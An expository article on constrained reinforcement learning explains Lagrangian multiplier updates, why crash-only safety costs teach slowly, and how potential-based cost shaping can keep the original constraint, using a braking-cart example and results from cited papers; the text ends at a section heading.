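# Dense safety costs from reachability and barrier analysis in Lagrangian reinforcement learning

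## Constrained reinforcement learning and a braking example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost signal that represents harm, and the agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost within a limit. Lagrangian methods, a widely used family of algorithms for this problem, multiply the cost by an adjustable weight and subtract the result from the reward. In many tasks, the designer can specify only what counts as failure, such as a collision, so the cost stays at zero until a failure happens. Dense safety costs are meant to provide a signal earlier, using an analysis of how the system moves to estimate danger at every step, even while the agent is still safe.

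Most training takes place in simulation, where a crash injures nobody. In the 2019 OpenAI paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected this to change because some things, such as the way people interact with AI systems, are hard to simulate. Agents would then have to learn in the real world, where their mistakes during training could cause harm.

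### The constrained decision problem

At each time step t the agent observes a state s_t, a description of its situation, and picks an action a_t. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward r_t and a cost c_t. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing: for every state it gives the probability of each action. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less than earlier ones, and two totals then describe how good and how harmful a policy is:

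J_r(π) = E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …]

J_c(π) = E[c_0 + γ c_1 + γ² c_2 + …]

E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, given randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment. With γ = 1, the totals are undiscounted sums.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem of this kind with a budget b, the largest expected total cost allowed. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The task is to find the policy with the highest J_r(π) among those with J_c(π) ≤ b. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough here.

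### One round of Lagrangian training

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one number and have no place for a side condition. The Lagrangian folds the condition into that number:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm searches for the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier that minimizes it. When a policy exceeds its cost budget, J_c − b is positive and a larger λ makes L smaller, so the algorithm raises λ and cost weighs more heavily against reward. When the policy stays below its budget, J_c − b is negative and the algorithm lowers λ, to a minimum of zero, where the agent ignores cost.

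Training repeats one round many times over. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records every state, action, reward and cost. From these records the algorithm fits two critics. A critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts a future total. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) predicts the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and keeps to its current policy afterwards. The cost critic Q_c(s, a) does the same for cost. A standard way to fit the cost critic is to move its prediction for each recorded step towards

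c_t + γ Q_c(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),

which is the cost just observed plus the discounted prediction for the step after it.

The policy changes next. The algorithm shifts probability towards actions for which Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a) is high, and this amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on a combined signal, r_t − λ c_t. The budget plays no part in this step, since λb is the same for every policy. It comes in when the algorithm adjusts the multiplier. Girstl and colleagues write that update as

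λ ← max(0, λ + α(C_ep − b)),

where C_ep is the cost measured in the episode and α is a step size. Take a budget of 0.05 and a cost of 1 per crash, and use the average over a batch of 100 episodes in place of a single one. If 12 episodes end in a crash, the measured cost is 0.12, which is 0.07 over budget, and with α = 1 the multiplier rises by 0.07. If only two crash in a later batch, it falls by 0.03.

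Some algorithms train a single critic on the combined signal, which avoids the need for a second network. Girstl and colleagues point out that each large change in λ then makes the whole critic out of date, and relearning it is slow. With separate critics, λ is used only when the agent compares actions. The separate cost critic also matters because it is the only part of the algorithm that estimates how much cost lies ahead in a state where nothing has happened yet, and it can learn this only from the recorded costs.

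The method is sound in theory. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that constrained problems of this kind have no duality gap, meaning that the best value of the Lagrangian problem equals the best value of the original one. Finding the right multiplier is harder. Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight standard simulated tasks, and the best λ depended heavily on the task. They compared two automatic update rules and found neither consistently better. The simple rule above can also make λ and the cost oscillate around the budget.

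### A budget on cost and a rule against entering

A budget on accumulated cost permits some harm, and the designer chooses how much. Girstl and colleagues test their agent in a set of rooms, one of which contains a goal. The agent incurs a cost of 1 for every step it takes inside a marked cell, and the budget is 5, so a policy can cross a marked cell on its way to the goal and still be acceptable. Spoor and colleagues use cost limits from 10 to 400 in their experiments. Limits of that size suit wear, energy use or time spent above a speed limit.

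They do not suit cases such as a pedestrian in the road, where the natural constraint is that the agent never enters certain states. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) lists constraints that must hold at every state among the most common in real applications, with autonomous driving and robot manipulation as examples. A softer version allows a small probability of ever entering the forbidden states.

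An indicator cost, which is 1 when the agent is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, seems to turn the second kind of constraint into the first. It does so only in part. Imagine one policy that enters the unsafe region in one episode out of ten and then stays for ten steps, and another that enters in every episode and leaves after a single step. Both have an expected undiscounted cost of 1, although the probability of failure is 0.1 for the one and 1 for the other. The budget cannot tell them apart. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general relation, which follows from Boole's inequality (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities):

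P(the agent is ever in an unsafe state) ≤ E[number of steps in unsafe states]

A budget of b on the expected count keeps the probability of failure at or below b, but it can be stricter than intended. With a limit of 0.1, a policy that fails in one episode out of ten, with an average count of ten per failed episode, would meet the limit on probability but exceed the budget by a factor of ten. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) compare the two formulations and also note that a suitable cost can make the budget imply the limit on probability, though the two are not equivalent. They extended their training method to handle the probability directly and tested it on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

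The gap closes if the episode ends at the first failure. Let C be the total undiscounted cost of one episode. The agent can enter an unsafe state at most once, so C is either 0 or 1, and its average is

J_c = E[C] = 0 · P(no failure) + 1 · P(failure) = P(failure).

A budget of 0.01 now means exactly that at most one episode in a hundred may end in failure.

Two details of the set-up can make J_c differ from the probability of failure. First, with a discount factor γ below 1, a crash at step t adds only γ^t to the episode's total cost, so J_c understates the probability of failure, more so when crashes come later. Second, episodes have a maximum length in practice. If an episode ends one step before an unavoidable crash, its recorded cost is zero.

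Setting the budget b to zero restores the strict rule, because costs are never negative and their expected sum can be zero only if every cost is zero (leaving aside events of probability zero). *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats the accumulated constraint with a threshold of zero as equivalent to the rule that holds at each step. But the Lagrangian update works poorly with a zero budget, because the measured excess C_ep − b is never negative and so λ can never fall. Any larger budget allows failures at some rate, and the update does not prevent a much higher rate while the policy is still learning, because the agent learns about the limit by exceeding it.

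### The braking cart

A small example makes the difficulty visible. A cart is x metres from a wall and moves towards it at speed v, in metres per step. On each step it picks an action a: −1 to brake, 0 to coast or +1 to speed up. Its speed changes before it moves:

v' = max(0, v + a)

x' = x − v'

The primes mark the values after the step, and the maximum with zero keeps the cart from rolling backwards. If x' is 0 or less, the cart has hit the wall, the cost is 1 and the episode ends. Every other step costs 0. A reward for distance covered would give the cart a reason to drive fast, but no calculation here depends on the exact reward. Writing a state as (x, v), compare what full braking achieves from (6, 4) and from (7, 4), one metre further back:

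| Step | From (6, 4) | Cost | From (7, 4) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3) | 0 | (4, 3) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1), crash | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | – | – | (1, 0), stopped | 0 |

A cart braking from speed 4 travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres before it stops, so a cart six metres from the wall reaches it even under full braking. Coasting or speeding up cannot help, because full braking gives the lowest possible speed at every step and so keeps the cart as far from the wall as possible. The crash from (6, 4) is therefore certain from the outset and happens by the third step at the latest. The indicator cost of the first two braking steps is still zero, the same as for a cart parked a hundred metres away.

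A state like (6, 4) is unrecoverable, meaning that it is not yet unsafe but no sequence of actions avoids failure. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) define such states as "irrecoverable" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* and note that the definition is close to one by Hans and colleagues from 2008. They illustrate it with two cars approaching a pedestrian, one of which will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once, while the other still has room to slow down. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives nearly the same example, a car moving too fast and too close to the unsafe region. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls the existence of such states a major challenge for safe reinforcement learning.

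Papers use different terms for such states. Thomas and colleagues call (6, 4) unsafe because failure is inevitable from it. Under the definitions in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), it would be safe but not viable, where "safe" describes only the present moment and "viable" means that some policy can keep the system out of failure. The second usage fits the cart better, since the difficulty is that the present moment looks fine. The paper's definition of viability also covers systems with random disturbances, where requiring certainty would be too strict. A state is then viable if some policy avoids failure for a fixed number of steps with a high probability chosen in advance.

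A cart in a recoverable state can avoid a crash, but it may still have one. From (7, 4) the cart has to brake on all four steps. If it coasts on the first, it arrives at (3, 4) and hits the wall within two steps whatever it does. If it brakes once and then coasts, it reaches (1, 3), one metre from the wall, and cannot slow below a speed of 2 in time. Whether (7, 4) is dangerous therefore depends on the policy. The best possible policy never crashes from there, but a half-trained one that brakes nine times out of ten will brake on all four steps only about 66 per cent of the time.

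Yang and colleagues studied a related continuous task, in which a vehicle must avoid an obstacle with as little braking as possible and can decelerate at up to 10 metres per second squared. One of their controllers planned with a model of the vehicle and enforced the no-collision rule for a limited number of future steps. With too few steps, it crashed from some states in which immediate full braking would have prevented the collision. Its plans satisfied the rule over those few steps until no available action could. Planning over more steps enlarged the set of starting states from which the vehicle stayed safe.

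The cart's designer can easily specify the wall. Specifying the unrecoverable states is harder because they depend on how the cart brakes, and for a real robot nobody may know them in advance. Thomas and colleagues therefore do not assume that an engineer could supply them. For the cart, the unrecoverable states can be calculated from speed and distance in two lines of arithmetic, but the indicator cost contains none of this information. In AIhub's *Extending the reward structure in reinforcement learning* (2026), Tanmay Ambadkar proposes to try supplying the missing warning as a cost, using formal methods to analyze the system. This raises the questions of whether such analysis can produce that cost, and whether an agent trained on it would still be solving the designer's original problem, with the same limit on the probability of a crash.

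## Why a cost charged only at failure teaches slowly

An indicator cost sets the right limit for the cart, and a cost critic can in principle learn from crashes alone that (6, 4) is hopeless. Training is still slow, for several reasons that need different remedies. The critic has few crashes to learn from, and information from each crash spreads only gradually to its estimates for earlier states. The Lagrange multiplier responds late to a noisy measurement. The shortage of crashes also gets worse as training succeeds, because a safer policy crashes less often and so produces less evidence about danger.

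### Few crashes to learn from

Suppose a policy crashes in 1 per cent of episodes. The probability that a batch of 100 episodes contains no crash at all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Every recorded cost in such a batch is zero, exactly as it would be for a policy that never fails. More data helps, but slowly. If p is the failure rate and n the number of independent episodes, the standard error of the measured rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

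√((1 − p) / (n p)).

When the crash probability p is small, the relative error in its estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of crashes. If p is 1 per cent, the error is about 100 per cent after 100 episodes and still about 10 per cent after 10,000, and halving it again takes four times as many episodes. That is the error in a single number, the average over all starting states. The critic has to estimate a separate value for each state and action from the same hundred or so crashes.

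The usual way of training a critic, which minimises the squared difference between predictions and outcomes, adds to the problem because a critic that predicts zero everywhere already has a low error. For the undiscounted cost of a whole episode, its mean squared error is 0.01. Predicting the true average of 0.01 every time lowers the error only to 0.0099. The critic can reduce the error much further by separating dangerous states from harmless ones, but it needs enough crashes to learn what they have in common. Each episode ends at its first failure, so even a failed episode supplies only one non-zero cost.

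Measured violation rates show the same pattern. In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with three binary costs, each equal to 1 on any step when a joint exceeded its limit on position, velocity or torque. One baseline, which did not use the costs, was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Late in training, its three violation rates averaged 8.3, 0.4 and 0.014 per cent, and the reported spreads were about 1, 5 and 19 per cent of those averages. The formula above predicts relative spreads in a ratio of roughly 1 to 5 to 25. The match can only be loose because successive steps of one robot are not independent, but the rarest violation clearly gave the least reliable measurement.

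### From the crash back to its cause

The critic's target at each step includes its own prediction for the next step, so the effect of a crash has to spread backwards through the predictions. On the path from (6, 4) to the wall, only the last step has a cost. Suppose the critic is a table that starts with zeros, and the algorithm replaces each entry with its target in the order the steps happened. The first crash raises the entry for (1, 2), but the entry for (3, 3) stays at zero because its target used the old prediction for (1, 2). The entry for (3, 3) rises after the second crash, and the entry for (6, 4) after the third. A cart moving at 20 metres per step needs 190 metres to stop. If it starts braking exactly 190 metres from the wall, it hits the wall on the nineteenth step, and the table needs nineteen crashes along the same path before the entry for the first state rises above zero.

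Practical algorithms learn faster than this because a neural network generalises between similar states and many algorithms use targets that span several steps. Spoor and colleagues used generalised advantage estimation, which scores an action by adding up the critic's prediction errors over the following steps, with weights that shrink at each step. Their discount factor of 0.99 and further decay factor of 0.95 reduce the weight by about 6 per cent per step. While the critic still predicts zero everywhere, a crash 50 steps after an action therefore has a weight of less than 0.05 in that action's score. A decay factor closer to 1 would give the crash more weight, but it would also add more random variation from the steps in between.

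Discounting shrinks the predicted cost of a distant crash even when the critic is perfect. With γ = 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen in 200 steps has a value of 0.99^200, or about 0.13, the same as a 13 per cent chance of crashing now. If the distant crash has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, its value is 0.0013, which can easily be smaller than the network's errors. Setting the discount factor for cost to 1 prevents this shrinkage, but *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that if the reward is still discounted, the optimal policy may have to depend on what happened earlier in the episode as well as on the present state.

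In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to reach a target within 15 steps without touching an obstacle. The safety part of its training signal was a reward of λ at the last step if it had succeeded, and zero otherwise. They identify this sparsity as the bottleneck for reinforcement learning and warn that it can make learning slow or even unstable. They therefore trained in stages. In the first, they set λ high and started the vehicle from random points across the area, so that some episodes began close to the target. The vehicle then trained from its real starting point, and the algorithm adjusted λ only after that.

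### A multiplier that follows noise, and follows it late

If the budget b is 0.005 and a policy fails in 1 per cent of episodes, twice the permitted rate, the multiplier λ should rise. But 37 per cent of 100-episode batches contain no crash, so their measured cost is zero and λ falls. On average λ rises by 0.005α per batch, where α is the step size. The measured failure rate has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the noise in each update is about twice the average rise. It takes 16 batches, or 1,600 episodes, for the accumulated rise to reach twice the accumulated noise. λ can also rise when it should fall, because a policy that fails at half the permitted rate still has at least one crash in 22 per cent of batches, and each of those batches raises λ.

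Larger batches make the measurement less noisy. Schmid and colleagues estimated the probability of success from 1,000 simulated runs before each change to λ. With 1,000 episodes per batch in the example above, λ would fall in only about 3 per cent of batches. Each update would then involve ten crashes on average, which is harmless in simulation but unacceptable on a real vehicle.

The delay remains even when the cost is measured precisely. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used control engineering to explain its consequences. The ordinary update to λ adds up all past excesses over the budget, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the budget. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below the budget, and λ falls until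 the cost climbs past the budget again. The cost and λ therefore oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, and the policy overshoots the budget in both directions.

Stooke and colleagues describe the motion with an equation that goes back to a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. For a constraint that must hold exactly, g(x) = 0, and for small learning steps, it reads

ẍ + A ẋ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0.

Here x is the vector of policy parameters, g(x) is the excess J_c − b, and dots denote rates of change during training. The matrix A depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. The equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy towards the budget and A ẋ acts as friction, but if the friction is weak, the policy swings back and forth. When λ also contains a term proportional to the current excess, with strength K_P, the friction matrix becomes A +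 K_P ∇g ∇gᵀ. The added part is never negative, so it can only damp the motion.

The full rule is known as PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D D)

Here e is the current excess, I is the accumulated excess, and D is the latest increase in cost. The proportional term acts as soon as the cost exceeds the budget, and the derivative term raises λ while the cost is still rising. On a robot task with a cost limit of 200, the cost oscillated throughout training under the ordinary rule, while the PID rule damped the oscillation and kept the cost within the limit. *CRPO* (2020), which proposed an algorithm without a multiplier, likewise attributed the slow response of Lagrangian methods to their indirect control of cost, and said these methods can be very sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate.

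Faster reactions are less useful when the measurement is mostly noise. If a policy's failure rate stays at 1 per cent, the difference between its measured rates in two successive 100-episode batches has a standard deviation of 0.014, nearly three times the budget of 0.005. A derivative term would respond to that difference as if it were a change in behaviour. Averaging over several batches reduces the noise but brings back some of the delay that the term is meant to remove.

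Spoor and colleagues tested how well automatic multiplier updates work when costs are plentiful. They compared the ordinary update and a PID-type update with a fixed multiplier from their sweep. They used two cost limits for each of four navigation and four locomotion tasks, giving 16 settings, and averaged each result over ten training runs.

| Multiplier | Settings with average cost within the limit | Settings with the best return among methods within the limit |
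|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Ordinary update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID-type update | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining setting, a navigation task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. Costs also varied widely between runs. On one locomotion task with a limit of 25, the PID-type update had an average cost of 16.76 with a standard deviation of 28.28, so some runs probably far exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues tried only one configuration of Stooke and colleagues' method and set K_D to zero, which removes the derivative term, so the comparison does not settle the method's value. It does show that choosing λ is difficult even when every batch contains many costs.

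Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report more serious failures. They compared PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO, with a shield that restricts the agent's actions to keep its probability of failure within a bound. The test problems were small, such as a 9 × 9 grid with bombs. With bounds between 0.001 and 0.05, PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint but failed to optimise the reward throughout. They then loosened the bound to 0.5 and reran six environments, three times each. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in any of them. They show learning curves for two of the six and describe the failure in those as "likely due to slow convergence of the dual variable", which is λ. Another standard method, which solves a small constrained problem at each update instead of slowly adjusting a multiplier, came close to the optimum in both.

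Their explanation is plausible. They started λ at 10 and used batches of 20,000 steps, so a million steps of training would allow 50 updates. If the agent never failed, the measured excess would be −0.5, and the ordinary rule with a step size of 0.1 would lower λ by 0.05 per update. That would leave λ at 7.5 after 50 updates, while reaching a goal on the bomb grid earns a reward of only 1. Too few failures is a less likely cause, since a policy that is allowed to fail in half of its episodes can produce plenty of them. The result is suggestive at best, because each environment had three runs and rewards were also sparse in most of these problems.

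### Success removes the evidence

As training lowers the failure rate from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected number of crashes in 10,000 episodes falls from 1,000 to 10, and the relative error of the measured rate grows from 3 per cent to 32 per cent. The relative error is therefore largest when the policy comes close to a strict budget, which is when the algorithm most needs an accurate estimate to determine whether the policy is within that budget.

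Keeping old crashes helps only in part. Algorithms that reuse stored experience can still train the critic on what happens after a bad action, but the stored crashes do not show how often the current policy takes such an action. PPO discards its data after each round of updates, so once crashes stop, its critic soon trains only on zeros. Its predictions near the wall can then drift towards zero while λ falls because no cost is measured, and the reward draws the policy back towards the wall until crashes return. In a training curve, this would be hard to distinguish from the oscillation that Stooke and colleagues describe.

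Ding and colleagues had the most trouble with their rarest violation, in which a four-legged robot exceeded its torque limit. They allowed this on at most 5 steps in 100,000. In five runs with different random seeds, the basic version of their method broke that threshold several times, although it earned a steady reward. When they tightened the threshold to 1 in 100,000, both versions of the method occasionally broke their constraints. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the small number of policies that satisfy such a strict limit. Difficulty measuring the violation rate may also have contributed, because at 1 in 100,000 it takes about ten million independent steps to observe a hundred violations.

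### What a better optimiser can repair

Two methods from 2026 attack the delay directly by adding to λ an amount that depends on the present excess. Ding and colleagues subtract a squared penalty from the Lagrangian:

L = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b) − (β/2) max(0, J_c(π) − b)²

In the policy update, the weight on cost becomes λ + β max(0, J_c − b). It increases as soon as the policy exceeds the budget, before λ has adjusted, and the extra term vanishes once the policy is back within the budget. Under standard assumptions, a finite β is enough for the solutions to match those of the original constrained problem, at least locally. A second version also uses the change in cost to update λ, much like the derivative term in PID control.

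Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, make the correction depend on how strongly the cost responds to a change in the policy. If the policy exceeds its budget by g, and the gradient ∇g gives the slope of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters, the smallest change that removes the excess has length g / ‖∇g‖. Where the slope is steep, a small step is enough and a large one would overshoot. Their weight on cost is

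λ + f · max(0, g) / (‖∇g‖² + ε),

where f is the fraction of the excess to remove and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The extra term again vanishes within the budget, so it leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged.

On nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, the method recovered quickly after violations and often achieved higher returns than the alternatives. In a navigation task with buttons, its return was 10.15, compared with 9.05 for PPO-Lagrangian, at nearly the same average cost. For a one-legged hopping robot, the returns were 1,692 and 607, respectively. However, on one of the running tasks, the PID method's return was about 40 per cent higher, and it stayed within the cost limit.

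Neither method adds information about crashes that did not happen. In a batch without a crash, the measured cost is below the budget and the extra term is zero, however dangerous the policy may be. A batch with a single crash provides only one failed episode for estimating ∇g. If the critic has learned almost nothing and its predictions are nearly flat, the estimated slope is close to zero, and dividing by its square can turn a small measurement error into a large correction. Belouadah and colleagues smooth and cap this factor, and acknowledge that cost-gradient estimates may become noisy when costs are sparse. Ding and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied β. Their robot met all its limits when β was up to 20 times the multiplier's learning rate, but broke some at larger values. They suggest that a large penalty amplifies estimation noise, though they had also left another setting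 unadjusted.

Ding and colleagues' results also show that plain PPO-Lagrangian can sometimes learn from sparse costs. Trained on the same binary costs, it kept its violation rates within the limits, or exceeded them by no more than about a tenth, on all four of their simulated benchmarks. On the four-legged robot, the new method earned about 2 per cent more reward. Learning was probably easier on these tasks because fast simulation on graphics processors supplied a lot of experience, and because a joint that moves too fast is usually the result of a very recent action, so the cost had to be linked to actions only a short time earlier.

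### A correct cost critic is already a dense warning

This success points to the best objection to dense costs, which is that a designer who adds one is doing by hand what the algorithm already does. A cost critic is meant to turn occasional costs into a prediction for every state. Under full braking and with γ = 0.99, the correct prediction is 0.98 at (6, 4), because the crash comes on the third step. It is zero for a cart that stays parked a hundred metres away, and somewhere in between for the half-trained policy at (7, 4). A correct critic thus ranks the states by danger long before a crash, and the policy update already uses that ranking.

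The objection is right that the best policy under a sparse cost is the one the designer wants, and an algorithm that knows how the system moves can find it. Schmid and colleagues also solved their vehicle problem with dynamic programming, which computes the value of every state by working backwards from the last step. The signal was just as sparse, but the computation covers every state, whether or not a vehicle has visited it. For a fixed λ, it took less than two minutes, while reinforcement learning needed between 91 and 132 minutes to find a policy. In three of the four environments, the dynamic programming policy also reached the target at lower cost. The comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity, since the researchers suspect that their staged training made the learned policies too cautious. Dynamic programming also becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows,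 which is why people use reinforcement learning.

The objection assumes that the critic is accurate. But a learning agent has to train its critic on a limited number of episodes, few of which contain a crash, so a sparse cost leaves the critic's estimates poor for most of training. A dense cost therefore helps by improving estimates from limited data, and this benefit should shrink as episodes become easier to collect.

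A dense cost based on a danger score has the same shortage of examples as the critic if the score is learned from the same crashes. Spreading the cost of a recorded crash over the preceding steps can place it closer to the action that caused the crash, but adds no crashes to the data. A dense cost can reduce the shortage only if it uses knowledge from another source, such as a model of how the system moves. For the cart, the designer can use the braking distance alone to mark every state with x ≤ v(v − 1)/2 as unrecoverable before the first crash.

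## When a denser cost keeps the original constraint

The designer could assign a cost to every step the cart spends in a state that the braking-distance formula marks as unrecoverable. This would give the cost critic far more to learn from, but it would also change the total that the budget limits, and therefore which policies the agent may choose. Whether the original constraint stays the same depends on how the designer combines the new signal with the old cost and which part of the algorithm receives it.

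### Four ways to change a cost

Let c_t be the original cost of step t and m_t some dense measure of danger. Let Φ(s) be a potential, here any function that is higher in more dangerous states.

| Operation | Cost charged at step t | Effect on which policies meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the cost | m_t | May admit policies that broke the limit and exclude policies that met it |
| Add a nonnegative cost | c_t + m_t, with m_t ≥ 0 | May exclude policies that met the limit, but admits no new ones |
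| Add a potential difference | c_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) | None, if the budget shifts too and two further conditions hold |
| Redistribute the cost | Any amounts with the same sum in every episode | None, if the total is undiscounted |

Replacing the crash cost with a denser one can penalize crashes too little and harmless behaviour too much. Suppose the designer drops the crash cost and assigns a cost of 0.1 to each step within five metres of the wall. A cart that hits the wall at a speed of 10 spends at most two steps in that zone and accumulates a cost of no more than 0.2, while a cart parked four metres from the wall for 100 steps accumulates 10. Adding a nonnegative cost to the crash cost is safer because the new total can never be smaller than the old one, so any policy that meets the limit on the new total also meets it on the old. However, some harmless policies no longer meet the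 limit.

### Three places where the signal can enter

Lagrangian training uses the cost in the policy update's penalty, the cost critic's target, and the multiplier update. In an algorithm with a separate cost critic, changing the critic's target also changes the policy's penalty, but a designer can add another penalty to the policy update without changing that target.

The algorithm enforces the limit on whichever cost the multiplier update uses. If the update uses the dense cost, training settles on a policy that keeps the dense cost within the budget, regardless of how often it crashes. If the update uses the true cost while the policy is penalized for the dense one, λ still rises until crashes are rare enough, provided the dense penalty reduces crashes at all. The resulting policy meets the original limit but may earn less reward than other policies that meet it, because it gave up reward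 to reduce the dense cost rather than crashes. For example, a penalty based on distance would keep the cart away from walls that it could safely approach at low speed. Designers can also shape the reward and leave the cost unchanged, as *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does.

### Adding a potential difference

The idea of potential-based shaping comes from work on rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding the change in a potential to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The same algebra works for costs. Let the shaped cost be

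c̃_t = c_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t).

A cost may depend on the next state in this way under the usual definition of a CMDP, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) also uses. Over an episode that ends in state s_T, the discounted total is

J_c̃(π) = J_c(π) + E[γ^T Φ(s_T)] − E[Φ(s_0)].

Everything in between cancels, because step 0 adds γΦ(s_1) and step 1, after discounting, subtracts γΦ(s_1) again. If the potential is zero in every final state, then

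J_c̃(π) = J_c(π) − E[Φ(s_0)].

The last term is the average potential of the starting states, which the policy does not influence. Every policy's total cost therefore shifts by the same amount, and J_c(π) ≤ b holds exactly when J_c̃(π) ≤ b − E[Φ(s_0)]. The same policies are permitted and the reward is unchanged, so the best permitted policy is also unchanged. With the shifted limit, the Lagrangian has the same value as before for every policy and every λ.

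Suppose γ = 1 and a cart starts at (12, 4) and coasts into the wall. The designer assigns potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to the three states along the way, and zero to the final state.

| Move | Potential before | Potential after | Original cost | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 4) to (8, 4) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (8, 4) to (4, 4) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (4, 4) to the wall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

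The shaped costs add up to 0.8, which is the original cost of 1 minus the starting potential of 0.2. Most of the cost now falls on the step that made the crash likely and the step that made it certain.

If the cart coasts once, to (8, 4), and then brakes, it passes through (5, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 1) and stops at (2, 0). The four states after (8, 4) have potentials of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the shaped costs are 0.3, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. They add up to −0.2, the same total as for a cart that brakes from the start. The near miss added a cost of 0.3, which the negative costs offset as the cart moved out of danger. The total costs of the near miss and the crash still differ by exactly 1.

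If the designer keeps the cost nonnegative by adding only the increases in potential to the crash cost, later decreases don't cancel them. The near miss then has a total cost of 0.3 and the crash 1.7. With a budget of 0.01, a policy that coasts once and then always brakes in time accumulates 30 times the allowed cost, although it never crashes. It would still be over budget if it did this in only one episode out of 20. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that shaping leaves the expected total along a loop unchanged, so a delivery robot that passes the same obstacle a hundred times accumulates no extra cost under a potential, whereas the nonnegative cost adds the increase on every pass.

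### Conditions that are easy to break

The most obvious mistake is to leave the budget unchanged. In the cart example, a budget of 0.01 on the original cost becomes −0.19 on the shaped cost. If the designer keeps 0.01 as the limit on the shaped cost, the agent may crash in up to 21 per cent of episodes. The budget can be negative because the shaped costs can be negative.

The potential must also be zero at the end of every episode. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the guarantee for problems that never end or that have an absorbing state, one the agent cannot leave. Simulated episodes often end at a time limit instead. If time runs out at (4, 4) and the potential stays at 0.9, the episode's shaped total is 0.7, almost as high as for a crash. The episode's recorded cost is zero, so the constraint has changed, perhaps for the better, since the crash was already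 certain when time ran out.

The discount in the shaping term has to match the discount in the total. Suppose the shaping term uses a discount of 0.99 while the budget applies to an undiscounted sum. A cart that waits in a state with a potential of 0.5 then has a shaped cost of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 on every step. After 200 steps these add up to −1, which is enough to offset a crash, so an agent could learn to wait in places the designer considers dangerous.

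Without further assumptions about the environment, only potential-based terms are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves this for rewards, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to cases where the designer already knows part of how states connect. Potentials may change over time, which matters if the agent learns its danger score during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* credits the time-dependent version to Devlin and Kudenko. It also describes a later method that converted arbitrary shaping signals into potentials, and a 2022 finding that this conversion can change the optimal policy.

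### What shaping does for the critic, and not for the multiplier

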